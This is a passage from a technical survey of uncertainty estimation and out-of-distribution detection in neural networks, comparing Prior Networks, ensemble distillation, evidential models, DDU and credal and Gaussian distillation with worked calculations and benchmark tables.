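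*FoMo X* (2026), which concerns general-purpose models for finding outliers in many different datasets, moves furthest from real data. The teacher is one network that runs repeatedly with randomly chosen units switched off, and the variation between runs serves as its uncertainty. The student is a small additional output trained entirely on artificially generated tasks to predict this uncertainty in one pass. The rank correlation between student and teacher reached about 99% on new artificial tasks and was at least 90% on most of the real datasets in a standard collection.

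This transfer is much better than what Penso and colleagues found with generated images. This may be because generated tasks can vary far more than images from a model that imitates a single dataset, so real datasets fall within the range of the training tasks. But a rank correlation over whole datasets is a lenient test. It does not measure errors in the level of uncertainty, and a student model could score 90% while giving poor uncertainty estimates for the few inputs furthest from its training data.

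## What the network is trained to predict on auxiliary inputs

Every auxiliary input needs a training target. The ensemble supplied it in the 2019 distillation experiments. The alternative is to give every auxiliary input the same fixed target, a wide distribution that represents ignorance. Prior Networks in their original form do this, as do the methods that train on noisy copies or pseudo-inputs at the edge of the data.

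A fixed target requires whoever assembles the auxiliary set to decide what counts as OOD. Malinin and colleagues point out that teacher labels remove this requirement. Suppose some photographs of cats slip into the auxiliary set of a classifier that has learned to recognize cats. The ensemble labels them as cats, which does no harm, while a fixed target trains the network to output high uncertainty for cats. The survey *Prior and Posterior Networks* (2021) accordingly lists the 2018 and 2019 Prior Networks among the methods that require OOD training data, and ensemble distribution distillation among those that don't.

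### Training towards a flat Dirichlet

Malinin and Gales (2018) chose the flat Dirichlet as the fixed target in *Predictive Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks*. Its concentrations are all 1, which makes every probability vector equally likely. They justified the choice by the principle of insufficient reason, that all predictions should be treated alike when there are no grounds to prefer one.

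The loss has one term for the training data and one for the auxiliary inputs. Malinin and Gales (2019), in *Reverse KL-Divergence Training of Prior Networks*, write it in a form equivalent to

$$
\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\mathrm{Dir}(\alpha(x))\,\big\|\,\mathrm{Dir}(\beta^{(y)})\big)\Big] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{aux}}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\mathrm{Dir}(\alpha(x))\,\big\|\,\mathrm{Dir}(1,\dots,1)\big)\Big],
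$$

where $\alpha(x)$ is the network's output and $\gamma$ is the weight of the auxiliary term. For a training image with label $y$, the target $\beta^{(y)}$ has a large concentration on class $y$, for example 101, and 1 on every other class. The experimenter sets this number by hand.

The 2018 loss used each divergence in the opposite direction, which inflated epistemic uncertainty where classes overlap. For example, if there are two classes and an input carries each label half the time, its targets are (101, 1) and (1, 101) in equal shares. The single Dirichlet that best fits this mixture under the 2018 loss has concentrations of about (0.21, 0.21) and 0.46 nats of epistemic uncertainty. A flat Dirichlet over two classes has only 0.19 nats, so the network would be more uncertain about a familiar but ambiguous input than about an OOD one. Under the 2019 loss, the best fit is the average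 of the two targets, (51, 51), and epistemic uncertainty falls to 0.005 nats.

Malinin and Gales saw the same pattern on artificial data with three overlapping classes and a thin shell of auxiliary points around them. With the 2018 loss, epistemic uncertainty was higher along the class boundaries than outside the data. Reversing the divergence corrected this and cut the error on CIFAR-10 from 14.7% to 7.5%, slightly below the 8.0% of an ordinary network.

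Distillation can safely use the original direction of the KL divergence, as the likelihood loss does, because it trains on an ensemble's predictions instead of labels. The ensemble gives several predictions for each input, and for an ambiguous image these lie near the middle of the probability simplex, while labels are always at its corners.

### The weight of the auxiliary term

The averaging property also shows what $\gamma$ does. Where training and auxiliary data overlap, the best concentrations lie between the two targets:

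$$
\alpha_c(x) = 1 + 100\,w(x)\,P(c\mid x), \qquad w(x) = \frac{p_{\text{train}}(x)}{p_{\text{train}}(x)+\gamma\,p_{\text{aux}}(x)} .
$$

Here $p_{\text{train}}$ and $p_{\text{aux}}$ are the densities of the two datasets, and $P(c\mid x)$ is the true probability of class $c$ given input $x$. The table shows the results for a ten-class problem, using a kind of image whose class is assumed to be certain and that is equally common in both datasets, such as the stray cats.

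| $\gamma$ | Concentration on the correct class | Probability of the correct class | Epistemic uncertainty (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.9 | 91% | 0.04 |
| 1 | 51.0 | 85% | 0.06 |
| 10 | 10.1 | 53% | 0.20 |
| (Flat Dirichlet) | 1.0 | 10% | 0.37 |

In practice, $\gamma$ determines how much the auxiliary training reduces the network's certainty on familiar images that resemble the auxiliary ones. It would have no effect if the datasets did not overlap and the network could fit both perfectly.

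### The same auxiliary data with both targets

Malinin and colleagues trained Prior Networks with the 2019 loss on the same training and auxiliary images that they used for their distilled students. The table gives AUROC computed from epistemic uncertainty, except for the single ordinary network, which has only total uncertainty.

| Training data | Auxiliary inputs | OOD test set | Prior Network | Distilled student | Single network |
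|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | LSUN | 95.8 | 93.8 | 91.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet | 95.8 | 90.6 | 88.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet | 72.7 | 80.5 | 70.5 |
| TinyImageNet | CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 59.5 | 70.3 | 67.5 |
| TinyImageNet | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 100.0 | 75.3 | 71.7 |

On CIFAR-10, the Prior Networks beat the distilled students and even the ensemble of 100. A student that copies its teacher perfectly can only match it, while a network trained toward a fixed target isn't limited by a teacher's performance. But a fixed target can also make detection worse. With TinyImageNet as the training data, the Prior Network scored eight points lower at detecting LSUN scenes than a network trained without auxiliary inputs.

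The same network separated CIFAR-100 from TinyImageNet perfectly, which is suspicious because some classes, such as buses, appear in both datasets. A network that classified images by their content would make some mistakes. The perfect score suggests that this network relied on differences in how the images were made. Both CIFAR sets come from one collection of tiny web images, while TinyImageNet consists of shrunken versions of larger photographs. With CIFAR-10 as the outlier class, the network probably learned to detect "CIFAR-like" images, and LSUN scenes don't look like that.

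This would also fit the good result on CIFAR-10, where the training and auxiliary images came from the same collection, so the network had to separate them by content, and that skill carried over to other datasets. But CIFAR-100 with CIFAR-10 as its auxiliary set had the same advantage and still did badly. Ten classes of animals and vehicles may be too narrow a sample of what lies outside 100 classes. Malinin and colleagues acknowledge that this choice of auxiliary data handicapped the Prior Networks on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, so the comparison there partly tests how well each target works with a poor auxiliary set, and teacher labels worked much better.

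### Why the Prior Networks were badly calibrated

The Prior Networks were poorly calibrated on ordinary test images. Their calibration error was 12.0% on CIFAR-10 and 37.9% on CIFAR-100, compared with 2.2% and 5.6% for the distilled student with auxiliary inputs. For CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, Malinin and colleagues suspect that the flat target on the auxiliary images made the network under-confident in general.

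The target for the training images may matter more. On CIFAR-100, even an image whose class is certain has a target of 101 for that class and 1 for each of the other 99, so the correct class gets a probability of 101/200, or about 50%. The table extends this calculation to whole test sets. It assumes that the Prior Networks used the value of 100 from the 2019 paper and that their class probabilities would have been calibrated without the 1 added to each class's target.

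| Training data | Accuracy | Average confidence implied by the target | Implied calibration error | Measured calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 92.5% | 85.0% | 7.5 | 12.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 72.0% | 36.5% | 35.5 | 37.9 |
| TinyImageNet | 60.0% | 20.3% | 39.7 | 39.1 |

On the two larger tasks, the calculation accounts for nearly all of the error without reference to auxiliary inputs. If the assumptions hold, subtracting 1 from every concentration before computing the probabilities, or using a larger target, would remove much of the problem. The calibration figures are therefore weak evidence against flat targets for auxiliary inputs.

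Error detection is better evidence. Malinin and colleagues measured how well each model's confidence identifies the images it misclassifies, on a scale where 100 is a perfect ordering and 0 is a random one. The Prior Network scored 63.7 on CIFAR-100, against 74.0 for the distilled student and 72.5 for a single ordinary network. It was also the worst model on the other two tasks. The added ones can't explain this, because they shrink all confidences but keep them in the same order. Malinin and colleagues blame the auxiliary data and the weight $\gamma$, which seems plausible. CIFAR-10 contains trucks and CIFAR-100 contains pickup trucks, so a flat target for the trucks will lower the network's confidence on many pickup trucks it classifies correctly.

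### Sensitivity to architecture

Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024) did not reproduce the strong CIFAR-10 result when they retested Prior Networks alongside other Dirichlet methods in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* Their CIFAR-10 Prior Networks scored 74.0 against TinyImageNet, compared with 95.8 for the 2019 networks. They were also less accurate on ordinary test images, at 85.4% compared with 92.5%.

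Belief Matching is a useful comparison because its loss is equivalent to the Prior Network loss without the auxiliary term. The scores are AUROC values computed from epistemic uncertainty.

| Training data | OOD test set | Prior Network | Belief Matching | Distilled student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 72.6 | 97.5 | 95.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet | 74.0 | 87.4 | 89.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 74.8 | 71.5 | 78.1 |
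| CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet | 61.6 | 71.4 | 76.6 |

On CIFAR-10, the method without OOD data did much better. On CIFAR-100 the two methods were closer, and each did better on one test set. Shen and colleagues ran each method with its own recommended settings, which can include a different target concentration, so the comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of the auxiliary term.

They traced part of the weakness to the architecture. With CIFAR-10 as training data and CIFAR-100 as auxiliary data, they trained Prior Networks using VGG-16 and a ResNet, each with and without batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's activations by their mean and variance over the current batch. Detection depended on the architecture and improved without batch normalisation. Malinin and colleagues had left batch normalisation out of their Prior Networks but used it in their distilled students, which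 may explain some of the difference between the two studies.

The cause isn't clear. One possibility is that training and auxiliary images pass through the network in separate batches, each normalised by its own statistics. At test time the network uses one set of averages for all images, so the contrast it relied on in training disappears. Shen and colleagues see the problem as a limitation for large models, which usually contain batch-normalisation layers.

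### When the ensemble wrongly agrees

Teacher labels avoid these problems, but their quality depends on the teacher. If the ensemble members agree far from the training data, the student learns the same unwarranted confidence, and adding auxiliary inputs only makes it match the teacher more closely.

Jain, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Maximizing Overall Diversity for Improved Uncertainty Estimates in Deep Ensembles*, call this uncertainty collapse. They demonstrated it with training points from only two intervals of a wavy curve. To the left of the data, the four networks in an ensemble made nearly the same prediction, although no training points supported it. An ensemble of 120 networks also collapsed, so the problem wasn't just chance agreement among a few networks.

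Their remedy uses auxiliary inputs one stage earlier, while the ensemble itself is training. For regression, the $M$ members together minimise

$$
\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m}\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}\big[L(\theta_m;x,y)\big] \;-\; \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q}\big[\sigma^2_{\text{mod}}(x)\big],
$$

where $L$ is the usual loss, $\theta_m$ are the weights of member $m$, and $\sigma^2_{\text{mod}}(x)$ is the variance of the members' predicted means. The second term rewards disagreement on inputs drawn from a distribution $Q$. The reward needs a limit, or the members could lower the loss forever by moving apart, so Jain and colleagues scale the outputs to a bounded range. With four members and outputs between 0 and 1, the variance can't exceed 0.25.

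They take $Q$ to be uniform over all possible inputs and justify this with a minimax argument. With $N$ possible inputs, a uniform $Q$ has a KL divergence of at most $\ln N$ from any test distribution. Any other $Q$ gives some input a probability below $1/N$, and its divergence from a test distribution concentrated on that input exceeds $\ln N$. The uniform choice therefore protects against the worst case, but almost every image sampled uniformly is static, so the argument is no reason to expect good results on the photographs people encounter in practice.

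Uniform sampling also covers the region of the training data, where the usual loss brings the members' predictions back together if $\gamma$ is small enough. On the curve, $\gamma = 3$ raised uncertainty in the gaps and left it low near the data, while $\gamma = 10$ raised it everywhere. Jain and colleagues recommend the largest $\gamma$ that doesn't worsen predictions on held-out data.

They tested ensembles of four on predicting how strongly a protein binds to short DNA sequences, using 38 proteins and 300 training sequences for each. When the OOD set was the 10% of sequences that bind most strongly, the penalty improved the likelihood of the true values for 26 of the 38 proteins. When the set was sequences rich in the bases G and C, it did so for only 20. They also used the ensembles to choose which sequences to measure next in a search for strong binders. Over 30 rounds of ten sequences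 each, ensembles trained for disagreement got closer to the best sequence than plain ensembles did for 26 proteins.

The photograph task was to predict a person's age, and the oldest tenth of people formed the OOD set. The average negative log-likelihood on that set (lower is better) fell from 1.31 to 1.13. An older method that discourages similar errors on the training images alone reached 1.17, and scores varied by about 0.2 between runs, so the auxiliary static images probably did not contribute much.

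A variant of the method searches directly for inputs where predictions falsely agree. It draws uniform samples, moves each one a single gradient step towards lower variance, and then rewards disagreement there. This variant had the best average rank for OOD likelihood across nine standard regression datasets, but it can double the computation.

### Disagreement among the heads of one network

Steger, Knoll and colleagues (2024), in *Function Space Diversity for Uncertainty Prediction via Repulsive Last-Layer Ensembles*, avoid uniform sampling for images. They take a trained classifier, freeze everything except its last layer, and replace that layer with ten linear heads. Each head $i$ moves in the direction

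$$
\nabla\ln p(\theta_i\mid\mathcal{D}) \;-\; \frac{\sum_j \nabla k(f_i,f_j)}{\sum_j k(f_i,f_j)}, \qquad k(f_i,f_j)=\exp\!\Big(-\frac{\lVert f_i-f_j\rVert}{\nu}\Big),
$$

where the gradients are taken with respect to the head's own weights $\theta_i$, and $\mathcal{D}$ is the training data. The first term fits the head to the labels. The second pushes its predictions $f_i$ away from those of the other heads on a batch of auxiliary inputs, which Steger and colleagues call repulsion samples. The kernel $k$ is 1 when two heads make identical predictions and fades as they separate, at a rate set by $\nu$.

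They compared several kinds of repulsion samples for a network trained on CIFAR-100. The scores are AUROC from mutual information.

| Repulsion samples | TinyImageNet | Scenes (Places365) | Textures | House numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.5 | 78.8 | 85.6 | 85.9 |
| CIFAR-100 training images | 57.1 | 57.7 | 51.5 | 45.8 |
| Training images with shuffled patches | 81.2 | 81.3 | 90.2 | 86.1 |
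| TinyImageNet | 82.6 | 82.4 | 90.4 | 94.3 |
| Textures | 79.3 | 76.5 | 97.1 | 96.2 |
| (Ensemble of five full networks) | 80.7 | 77.7 | 83.9 | 82.3 |

Repulsion on the training images worked very badly because the heads learned to make different predictions on familiar images, which raised the uncertainty of inputs that should have scored low. With TinyImageNet as repulsion samples, the ten heads detected all of these test sets better than five full networks did, although they were less accurate on ordinary images (80.5% against 83.3%). Calibration stayed reasonable, with an error of 4.1%, compared with 6.8% for the original classifier.

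Repulsion on textures gave the best detection scores on textures, as expected, and on house numbers, but it made scene detection worse than with no repulsion. The TinyImageNet Prior Network had a more severe form of this problem. Rewarding disagreement at chosen inputs is much like setting a fixed target, because someone still has to decide where the network should be uncertain. Steger and colleagues say that repulsion won't help if the samples don't cover the kinds of input the model receives in use.

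Shuffled patches need no second dataset, but they are unreliable. They helped on most of the CIFAR-100 tests, but on CIFAR-10 they cut the detection score for house numbers from 92.6 to 77.9 and lowered scores on the other photograph sets as well. The frozen layers also limit detection, because if they map an unfamiliar image to the same features as a familiar one, no choice of heads can separate the two.

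The ten heads run in a single pass, so they need no distillation. The ensembles of Jain and colleagues still require one pass per member, which would make them good candidates for distillation, but the 2020 experiments did not include it. Malinin and colleagues suggested training a student on both an ensemble's predictions and Prior Network targets, but left this to future work.

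## Single-model estimates that use no auxiliary inputs

Auxiliary inputs help only if someone can find suitable ones, and a poor set can do harm. Researchers have therefore looked for a single network whose uncertainty rises far from its training data without training on inputs from there. Some train the network from labels alone, some measure how far an input's features lie from those of the training data, and others improve the distillation.

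### Evidential models trained from labels

Like a distilled student, an evidential classifier outputs a Dirichlet distribution, but it learns from ordinary labels. The distribution's total concentration should be high where the data support a prediction and low elsewhere.

Shen and colleagues worked out what this training converges to. The losses of Belief Matching and Posterior Networks turn out to be equivalent to the label term of Prior Networks, so each label sets the same kind of target, with a concentration of $1+s$ on the labelled class and 1 on the others. The experimenter chooses the strength $s$. Across all the labels that can occur at an input $x$, the best Dirichlet has the density

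$$
p^*(\pi\mid x)\;\propto\;\exp\Big(s\sum_c P(c\mid x)\ln\pi_c\Big)=\prod_c \pi_c^{\,s\,P(c\mid x)},
$$

which is a Dirichlet with concentrations $1+s\,P(c\mid x)$.

Suppose the true label probabilities at an input are (0.9, 0.1) and $s$ is 100. The density is then proportional to $\pi_1^{90}\pi_2^{10}$, so the target is Dirichlet(91, 11), whose concentrations add up to 102. The sum is the same for a single label as for an average over many, because the formula does not include the number of training examples.

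Counting labels would behave differently. With a flat Dirichlet prior, Bayes' rule adds 1 to a class's concentration each time its label appears. The table compares the two approaches when 90% of the labels belong to the first class, and gives epistemic uncertainty in nats.

| Labels seen at this input | Dirichlet from counting | Epistemic, counting | Epistemic, evidential target |
|---|---|---|---|
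| 10 | (10, 2) | 0.038 | 0.005 |
| 100 | (91, 11) | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| 1,000 | (901, 101) | 0.0005 | 0.005 |

Epistemic uncertainty should shrink as data accumulate, but the evidential target's epistemic uncertainty never does. Its aleatoric uncertainty is also wrong, because it depends on $s$. The labels in the example have an entropy of 0.33 nats, while the target's aleatoric uncertainty is 0.34 nats at $s=100$ and 0.41 nats at $s=10$.

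When Shen and colleagues trained evidential models on increasing amounts of real data, test accuracy rose but average epistemic uncertainty stayed almost constant. They varied the strength from 10 to 10,000 on CIFAR-10, and higher values always improved OOD detection. Replacing the original losses with a simple squared error on the logarithms of the concentrations gave similar detection scores. They conclude that these models are better understood as OOD detectors than as measures of uncertainty.

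Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024), in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, reached a related conclusion for classification, regression and count data. They compare a model's output with a reference distribution, roughly the spread of predictions that would come from retraining on many fresh datasets of the same size. Evidential models do not reproduce this distribution. Their uncertainty may rank one input above another, but its size has no reliable meaning. OOD detection needs only a ranking, so these models can still score well on it.

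The theorem applies only to inputs that the data distribution covers. The loss has no terms for other inputs, so it does not constrain the network's output there, as with a distilled student. Shen and colleagues illustrated this with 1,000 points from three clusters in a plane. Belief Matching, which uses neither auxiliary inputs nor a density model, could not distinguish the clusters from the empty space around them.

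Yet Belief Matching trained on CIFAR-10 was very good at detecting house numbers as out-of-distribution. Perhaps unfamiliar photographs only weakly activate the features learned for the ten classes, which would lower the total concentration. That would be a side effect of training on photographs, and the loss does not guarantee it.

### The case of regression

Amini, Schwarting and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Evidential Regression*, argued that defining a reasonable OOD dataset is difficult in most applications, and that their method makes one unnecessary. Their network outputs four numbers: a prediction $\hat y$ and three positive parameters $v$, $a$ and $b$, with $a>1$. Together these describe a distribution over the mean and variance of the target. The parameter $v$ acts as a count of imaginary observations supporting the mean. The two uncertainties are

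$$
\text{aleatoric}=\frac{b}{a-1},\qquad \text{epistemic}=\frac{b}{v\,(a-1)} .
$$

Training maximises the likelihood of the observed value $y$ under a Student-t distribution centred on $\hat y$, with $2a$ degrees of freedom and squared scale $b(1+v)/(va)$. It also minimises a penalty, $\lambda\,|y-\hat y|\,(2v+a)$, which discourages assigning strong evidence to wrong predictions.

They demonstrated the method on a noisy cubic curve, training on $x$ between −4 and 4 and testing between −6 and 6. Epistemic uncertainty grew outside the training range. But both parts of the loss apply only to training points, so this growth comes from how the network extrapolates. One curve is little evidence that other networks will extrapolate equally well.

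The likelihood doesn't determine the split between the two uncertainties, even on the training data. It depends on $b$ and $v$ only through $b(1+v)/v$, so different pairs can fit the data equally well. In the table, $a$ is 2 and all three rows have the same likelihood for every value of $y$.

| $v$ | $b$ | Aleatoric | Epistemic | Penalty for an error of 1, divided by $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
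| 10 | 1.82 | 1.82 | 0.18 | 22 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 1.82 | 2.2 |

The likelihood fixes the total at 2, and the penalty then favours the smallest $v$, where nearly all the uncertainty counts as epistemic. The best solution is therefore degenerate. Shen and colleagues cite an analysis by Meinert and colleagues that found this degeneracy, and conclude that the method's practical success is probably an artefact of optimisation.

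Amini and colleagues found that their network matched or beat ensembles on likelihood across nine standard datasets and ran in roughly a quarter of the time. This supports its estimates of total uncertainty on familiar inputs, which are the part of its uncertainty estimates that the likelihood determines.

### Density and distance in feature space

Another approach gives the network an output that has to change away from the data. A probability density must integrate to 1, so it cannot stay high everywhere. Posterior Networks, introduced in 2020, use this property. An encoder compresses each input $x$ to a short feature vector $z$, and a separate density model for each class estimates how common such features are in that class. The concentrations are

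$$
\alpha_c = 1 + N_c\,p(z\mid c),
$$

where $N_c$ is the number of training examples in class $c$. With 5,000 examples, a density of 0.02 gives a concentration of 101, while a density of one millionth gives 1.005. Far from every class, the output approaches a flat Dirichlet.

ReLU networks extrapolate linearly, which eventually makes a Dirichlet student certain but helps this design. As an input moves outward along a ray, its features eventually change linearly too, and they leave the high-density region unless that change is zero.

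The encoder is the weak point because nothing in its training keeps it from mapping unfamiliar inputs to the features of familiar ones. Shen and colleagues trained a Posterior Network on images, using a two-dimensional feature space so that they could plot the features. Uncertainty was high in the empty parts of the space, as intended, but the encoder placed the OOD images among the training images. Even a perfect density model could not correct this problem, which is called feature collapse.

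Deep Deterministic Uncertainty (DDU) tries to prevent collapse by controlling how much the network can change distances. It uses residual blocks, each of which adds a correction $g(x)$ to its input $x$. If $g$ stretches distances by at most a factor $c<1$, then

$$
(1-c)\,\lVert x-x'\rVert \;\le\; \big\lVert \big(x+g(x)\big)-\big(x'+g(x')\big)\big\rVert \;\le\; (1+c)\,\lVert x-x'\rVert ,
$$

so two different inputs can't end up in the same place. After training, the method fits a Gaussian distribution to the features of each class. The epistemic score is the negative log-likelihood of an input's features under these Gaussians together, which grows roughly with the square of the distance from the data. The entropy of the ordinary softmax output measures aleatoric uncertainty.

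This protection is limited in practice. With $c=0.5$ and eight blocks, the lower bound allows distances to shrink by a factor of 256. A ResNet-18 also reduces the 3,072 numbers of a CIFAR image to 512 features, and no continuous function can keep all points apart while reducing the number of dimensions. Even preserved distances may not be useful, since two pictures of dogs can differ in more pixels than a picture of a dog and a picture of an unfamiliar animal.

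Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) compared these approaches on CIFAR-10 using ResNet-18, as part of a benchmark of 23 methods in the software package *probly*. The table gives AUROC averaged separately over "near" OOD sets, which resemble the training images, and "far" ones. DUQ scores an input by using a radial basis function to compare its features with a centre for each class. NatPN, a successor to Posterior Networks, uses a single density model for all classes.

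| Method | Near OOD | Far OOD |
|---|---|---|
| Single ordinary network | 87.2 | 91.2 |
| Ensemble of ten | 90.1 | 92.8 |
| DDU | 89.9 | 93.5 |
| DUQ | 85.7 | 90.2 |
| Posterior Network | 83.7 | 88.7 |
| NatPN | 25.6 | 22.0 |

DDU matched the ensemble with one network and no auxiliary inputs, so on this task its features separated most unfamiliar images from familiar ones. DUQ did slightly worse than an ordinary classifier, even though radial basis functions avoid the overconfidence that Hein and colleagues proved for ReLU networks. Their proof concerns inputs arbitrarily far from the training data, but photographs stay within a bounded range, so avoiding this overconfidence evidently helps little with them.

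NatPN scored far below chance, which means it was usually more certain about the unfamiliar images. Shen and colleagues found the same inversion when they used mutual information as the score, with an AUROC of 17.8 on images of house numbers. The AUROC rose to 67.0 when they used the spread of the Dirichlet instead, so part of the problem lies in how the score is computed from the model's output.

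### Bootstrap-Distill

Shen and colleagues attribute the faults of evidential training to its use of a single fitted network, which does not show how the prediction would change with other data. They recommend training a Dirichlet student on the predictions of many networks, as in distribution distillation, but propose a different teacher called Bootstrap-Distill. They draw 100 random subsets, each containing 80% of the training images, and train one network on each. The student then learns the 100 predictions for every training image with the usual likelihood loss and temperature schedule, and without auxiliary inputs.

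This teacher probably has two advantages over networks that differ only in their random initialisation. First, the disagreement among its networks reflects how much the predictions depend on the particular training examples, so it should shrink as data accumulate. Shen and colleagues confirmed that the student's epistemic uncertainty fell steadily towards zero with more data. Second, each image is missing from about 20 of the 100 subsets, so some of its targets come from networks that could not have memorised its label.

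The table gives AUROC from epistemic uncertainty for CIFAR-10. The corrupted images are CIFAR-10 test images altered by blurring, shuffled pixels or changed contrast.

| OOD test set | Bootstrap-Distill | Student of an ordinary ensemble | Belief Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 97.2 | 95.8 | 97.5 |
| Clothing | 94.4 | 92.7 | 93.6 |
| TinyImageNet | 89.6 | 89.0 | 87.4 |
| Corrupted images | 98.2 | 95.7 | 98.8 |

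Bootstrap-Distill scored higher than the ordinary student on all four sets, though the difference on TinyImageNet is within the variation between runs. Changing the teacher improved detection of house numbers by 1.4 points, similar to the gains Malinin and colleagues got from auxiliary images on CIFAR-10. Belief Matching did about as well without any teacher. On CIFAR-100, both students outperformed the evidential models by a clearer margin.

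The comparison leaves out the teachers, so it doesn't show how much of their disagreement the students retained. The method also takes a lot of compute to train, and it performed better with more bootstrap networks, particularly on CIFAR-100.

### Credal ensemble distillation

Wang and colleagues replaced the Dirichlet with a range of probabilities for each class, from the lowest to the highest that any ensemble member assigns. All the probability vectors within these ranges form a credal set. Its total uncertainty is the highest entropy of any vector in the set, its aleatoric uncertainty is the lowest, and its epistemic uncertainty is the difference.

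For two members that predict (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), the probability of each class ranges from 0.1 to 0.9. The highest entropy within these ranges is 0.69 nats and the lowest is 0.33, so the credal measure of epistemic uncertainty is their difference, 0.37 nats, which equals the mutual information. The two measures differ when only one member of a larger ensemble disagrees. With nine members at (0.99, 0.01) and one at (0.01, 0.99), mutual information is 0.29 nats, while the credal measure is 0.64. The credal measure depends on the most extreme predictions, so it has the same value whether one member in ten disagrees or five do.

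For $C$ classes, the student has $2C+1$ outputs. They are a single probability vector $p^*$ for making predictions, the width $\Delta_c$ of each class's range, and a weight $\beta$ that places the ranges around $p^*$:

$$
\text{lowest}_c = p^*_c-\beta\,\Delta_c,\qquad \text{highest}_c = p^*_c+(1-\beta)\,\Delta_c .
$$

The loss adds the cross-entropy between the teacher's and the student's $p^*$ to the squared errors in the widths and the weight. Training uses a constant temperature of 2.5, without the schedule that Dirichlet students need. The transfer set contains only the CIFAR-10 training images.

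The teachers were ensembles of five networks. The table shows the average AUROC over 15 runs. The corrupted images cover 15 kinds of damage at five levels of severity.

| Architecture and OOD test set | Ensemble, epistemic | Ensemble, total | Credal student, epistemic | Dirichlet student, epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, house numbers | 90.0 | 91.5 | 93.6 | 90.9 |
| VGG-16, corrupted images | 93.2 | 96.5 | 96.5 | 93.8 |
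| ResNet-18, house numbers | 87.6 | 88.8 | 88.7 | 87.8 |
| ResNet-18, corrupted images | 92.4 | 96.3 | 97.4 | 95.6 |
| ResNet-50, house numbers | 89.5 | 94.9 | 96.7 | 86.8 |
| ResNet-50, corrupted images | 87.8 | 94.1 | 96.8 | 89.5 |

The credal student beat the ensemble's epistemic score in every row, by up to nine points. The ensemble always scored better with total uncertainty, and the student's advantage over that score was at most 2.7 points, with no advantage in two rows.

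Some of the student's gain over its teacher probably comes from the credal measure. Hofman and colleagues applied the same measure to their CIFAR-10 ensemble without retraining it, and the AUROC rose from 90.1 to 91.8 on near OOD images and from 92.8 to 95.2 on far ones. Wang and colleagues scored their teachers only with entropy and mutual information, so their comparison does not separate the effect of distillation from the effect of the measure.

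They also tested the method on tissue images from breast cancer patients, where the networks classified each image as tumour or non-tumour. The training images came from three medical centres that used one make of scanner, and the shifted test images came from two centres that used other makes. The researchers rejected the most uncertain images first and averaged the accuracy on the remaining images over all rejection rates. On the shifted images, ranking by epistemic uncertainty gave an average accuracy of 97.1% for the student and 95.9% for the ensemble. This shift is realistic, but the images still show the same tissue and the same two classes.

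The method has not been shown to work with many classes. With 100 or 1,000 classes, most of the teacher's probabilities are close to zero, which could make the regression on the widths unstable, so Wang and colleagues leave such problems to future work.

### Gaussian distillation

The Gaussian process that Park and colleagues fit to the ensemble has a simple form. For regression, each simulated member is

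$$
f(x)=\mu(x)+\Phi(x)^\top Z,
$$

where $Z$ is a vector of independent standard normal numbers that stays the same for all inputs. The student outputs the mean $\mu(x)$ and the loadings $\Phi(x)$, so the variance between members at $x$ is $\lVert\Phi(x)\rVert^2$. In classification, the same construction produces logits, with random numbers for each class.

This student can avoid the collapse that affects a Dirichlet student far from the data, because its simulated members can confidently predict different classes. Suppose the gap between two logits at distance $t$ along a ray is $t(1+rZ)$, where $Z$ is a standard normal number drawn once for each member. If $r$ is 1, 84% of members eventually predict one class and 16% the other, which gives 0.44 nats of epistemic uncertainty. If $r$ is 0.25, nearly all of them predict the same class and the uncertainty is below 0.001. The student's form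 lets members disagree at any distance, but its loss does not determine $r$ beyond the transfer set.

Park and colleagues give a bound that makes the dependence on the transfer set explicit. They call its inputs design points. Let $\hat p_x$ be the student's distribution over members' outputs at $x$ and $p_x$ the true one. If their means and covariances change at a limited rate, then

$$
d(\hat p_x,p_x)\;\le\; d(\hat p_{x'},p_{x'})+C\,\lVert x-x'\rVert ,
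$$

where $x'$ is the nearest design point, $C$ is a constant and $d$ is the $\ell_1$ distance between the distributions. This distance is never more than 2, so the bound says nothing once $C\lVert x-x'\rVert$ exceeds 2.

They conclude that design points should resemble the test data, and suggest using validation data, which have the same distribution as the training data. For regression they used the training inputs. If unfamiliar inputs are expected, the same bound could justify adding design points where those inputs are likely to be, which is the argument for auxiliary inputs.

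The main comparisons use ordinary test data. On CIFAR-100, the Gaussian student was 79.7% accurate, compared with 81.4% for the ensemble and 67.6% for a proxy Dirichlet student. Its calibration error was 9.5%, lower than Hydra's 12.7% but higher than the Dirichlet student's 7.4%. An experiment on distribution shift retrained the last layer after swapping the labels of CIFAR-10 classes. The images stayed familiar, so the experiment tests how reusable the features are and provides no evidence about OOD detection.

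### ImageNet

The ImageNet part of the benchmark by Hofman and colleagues is the largest comparison of ensembles, credal methods and evidential models. All methods used a ResNet-50. The near OOD sets contain objects that are outside the 1,000 ImageNet classes but easy to confuse with them, while the far sets contain textures and photographs of plants and animals. The scores are AUROC averaged over three runs.

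| Method | Networks | Near OOD | Far OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single ordinary network | 1 | 77.7 | 77.9 |
| Single network with temperature scaling | 1 | 78.8 | 80.3 |
| Laplace approximation | 1 | 78.5 | 82.1 |
| Ensemble | 10 | 78.3 | 82.0 |
| Credal wrapper | 10 | 80.0 | 82.8 |
| Credal relative likelihood | 10 | 80.6 | 82.7 |
| Efficient credal prediction | 1 | 64.4 | 67.8 |
| DDU | 1 | 68.1 | 79.8 |
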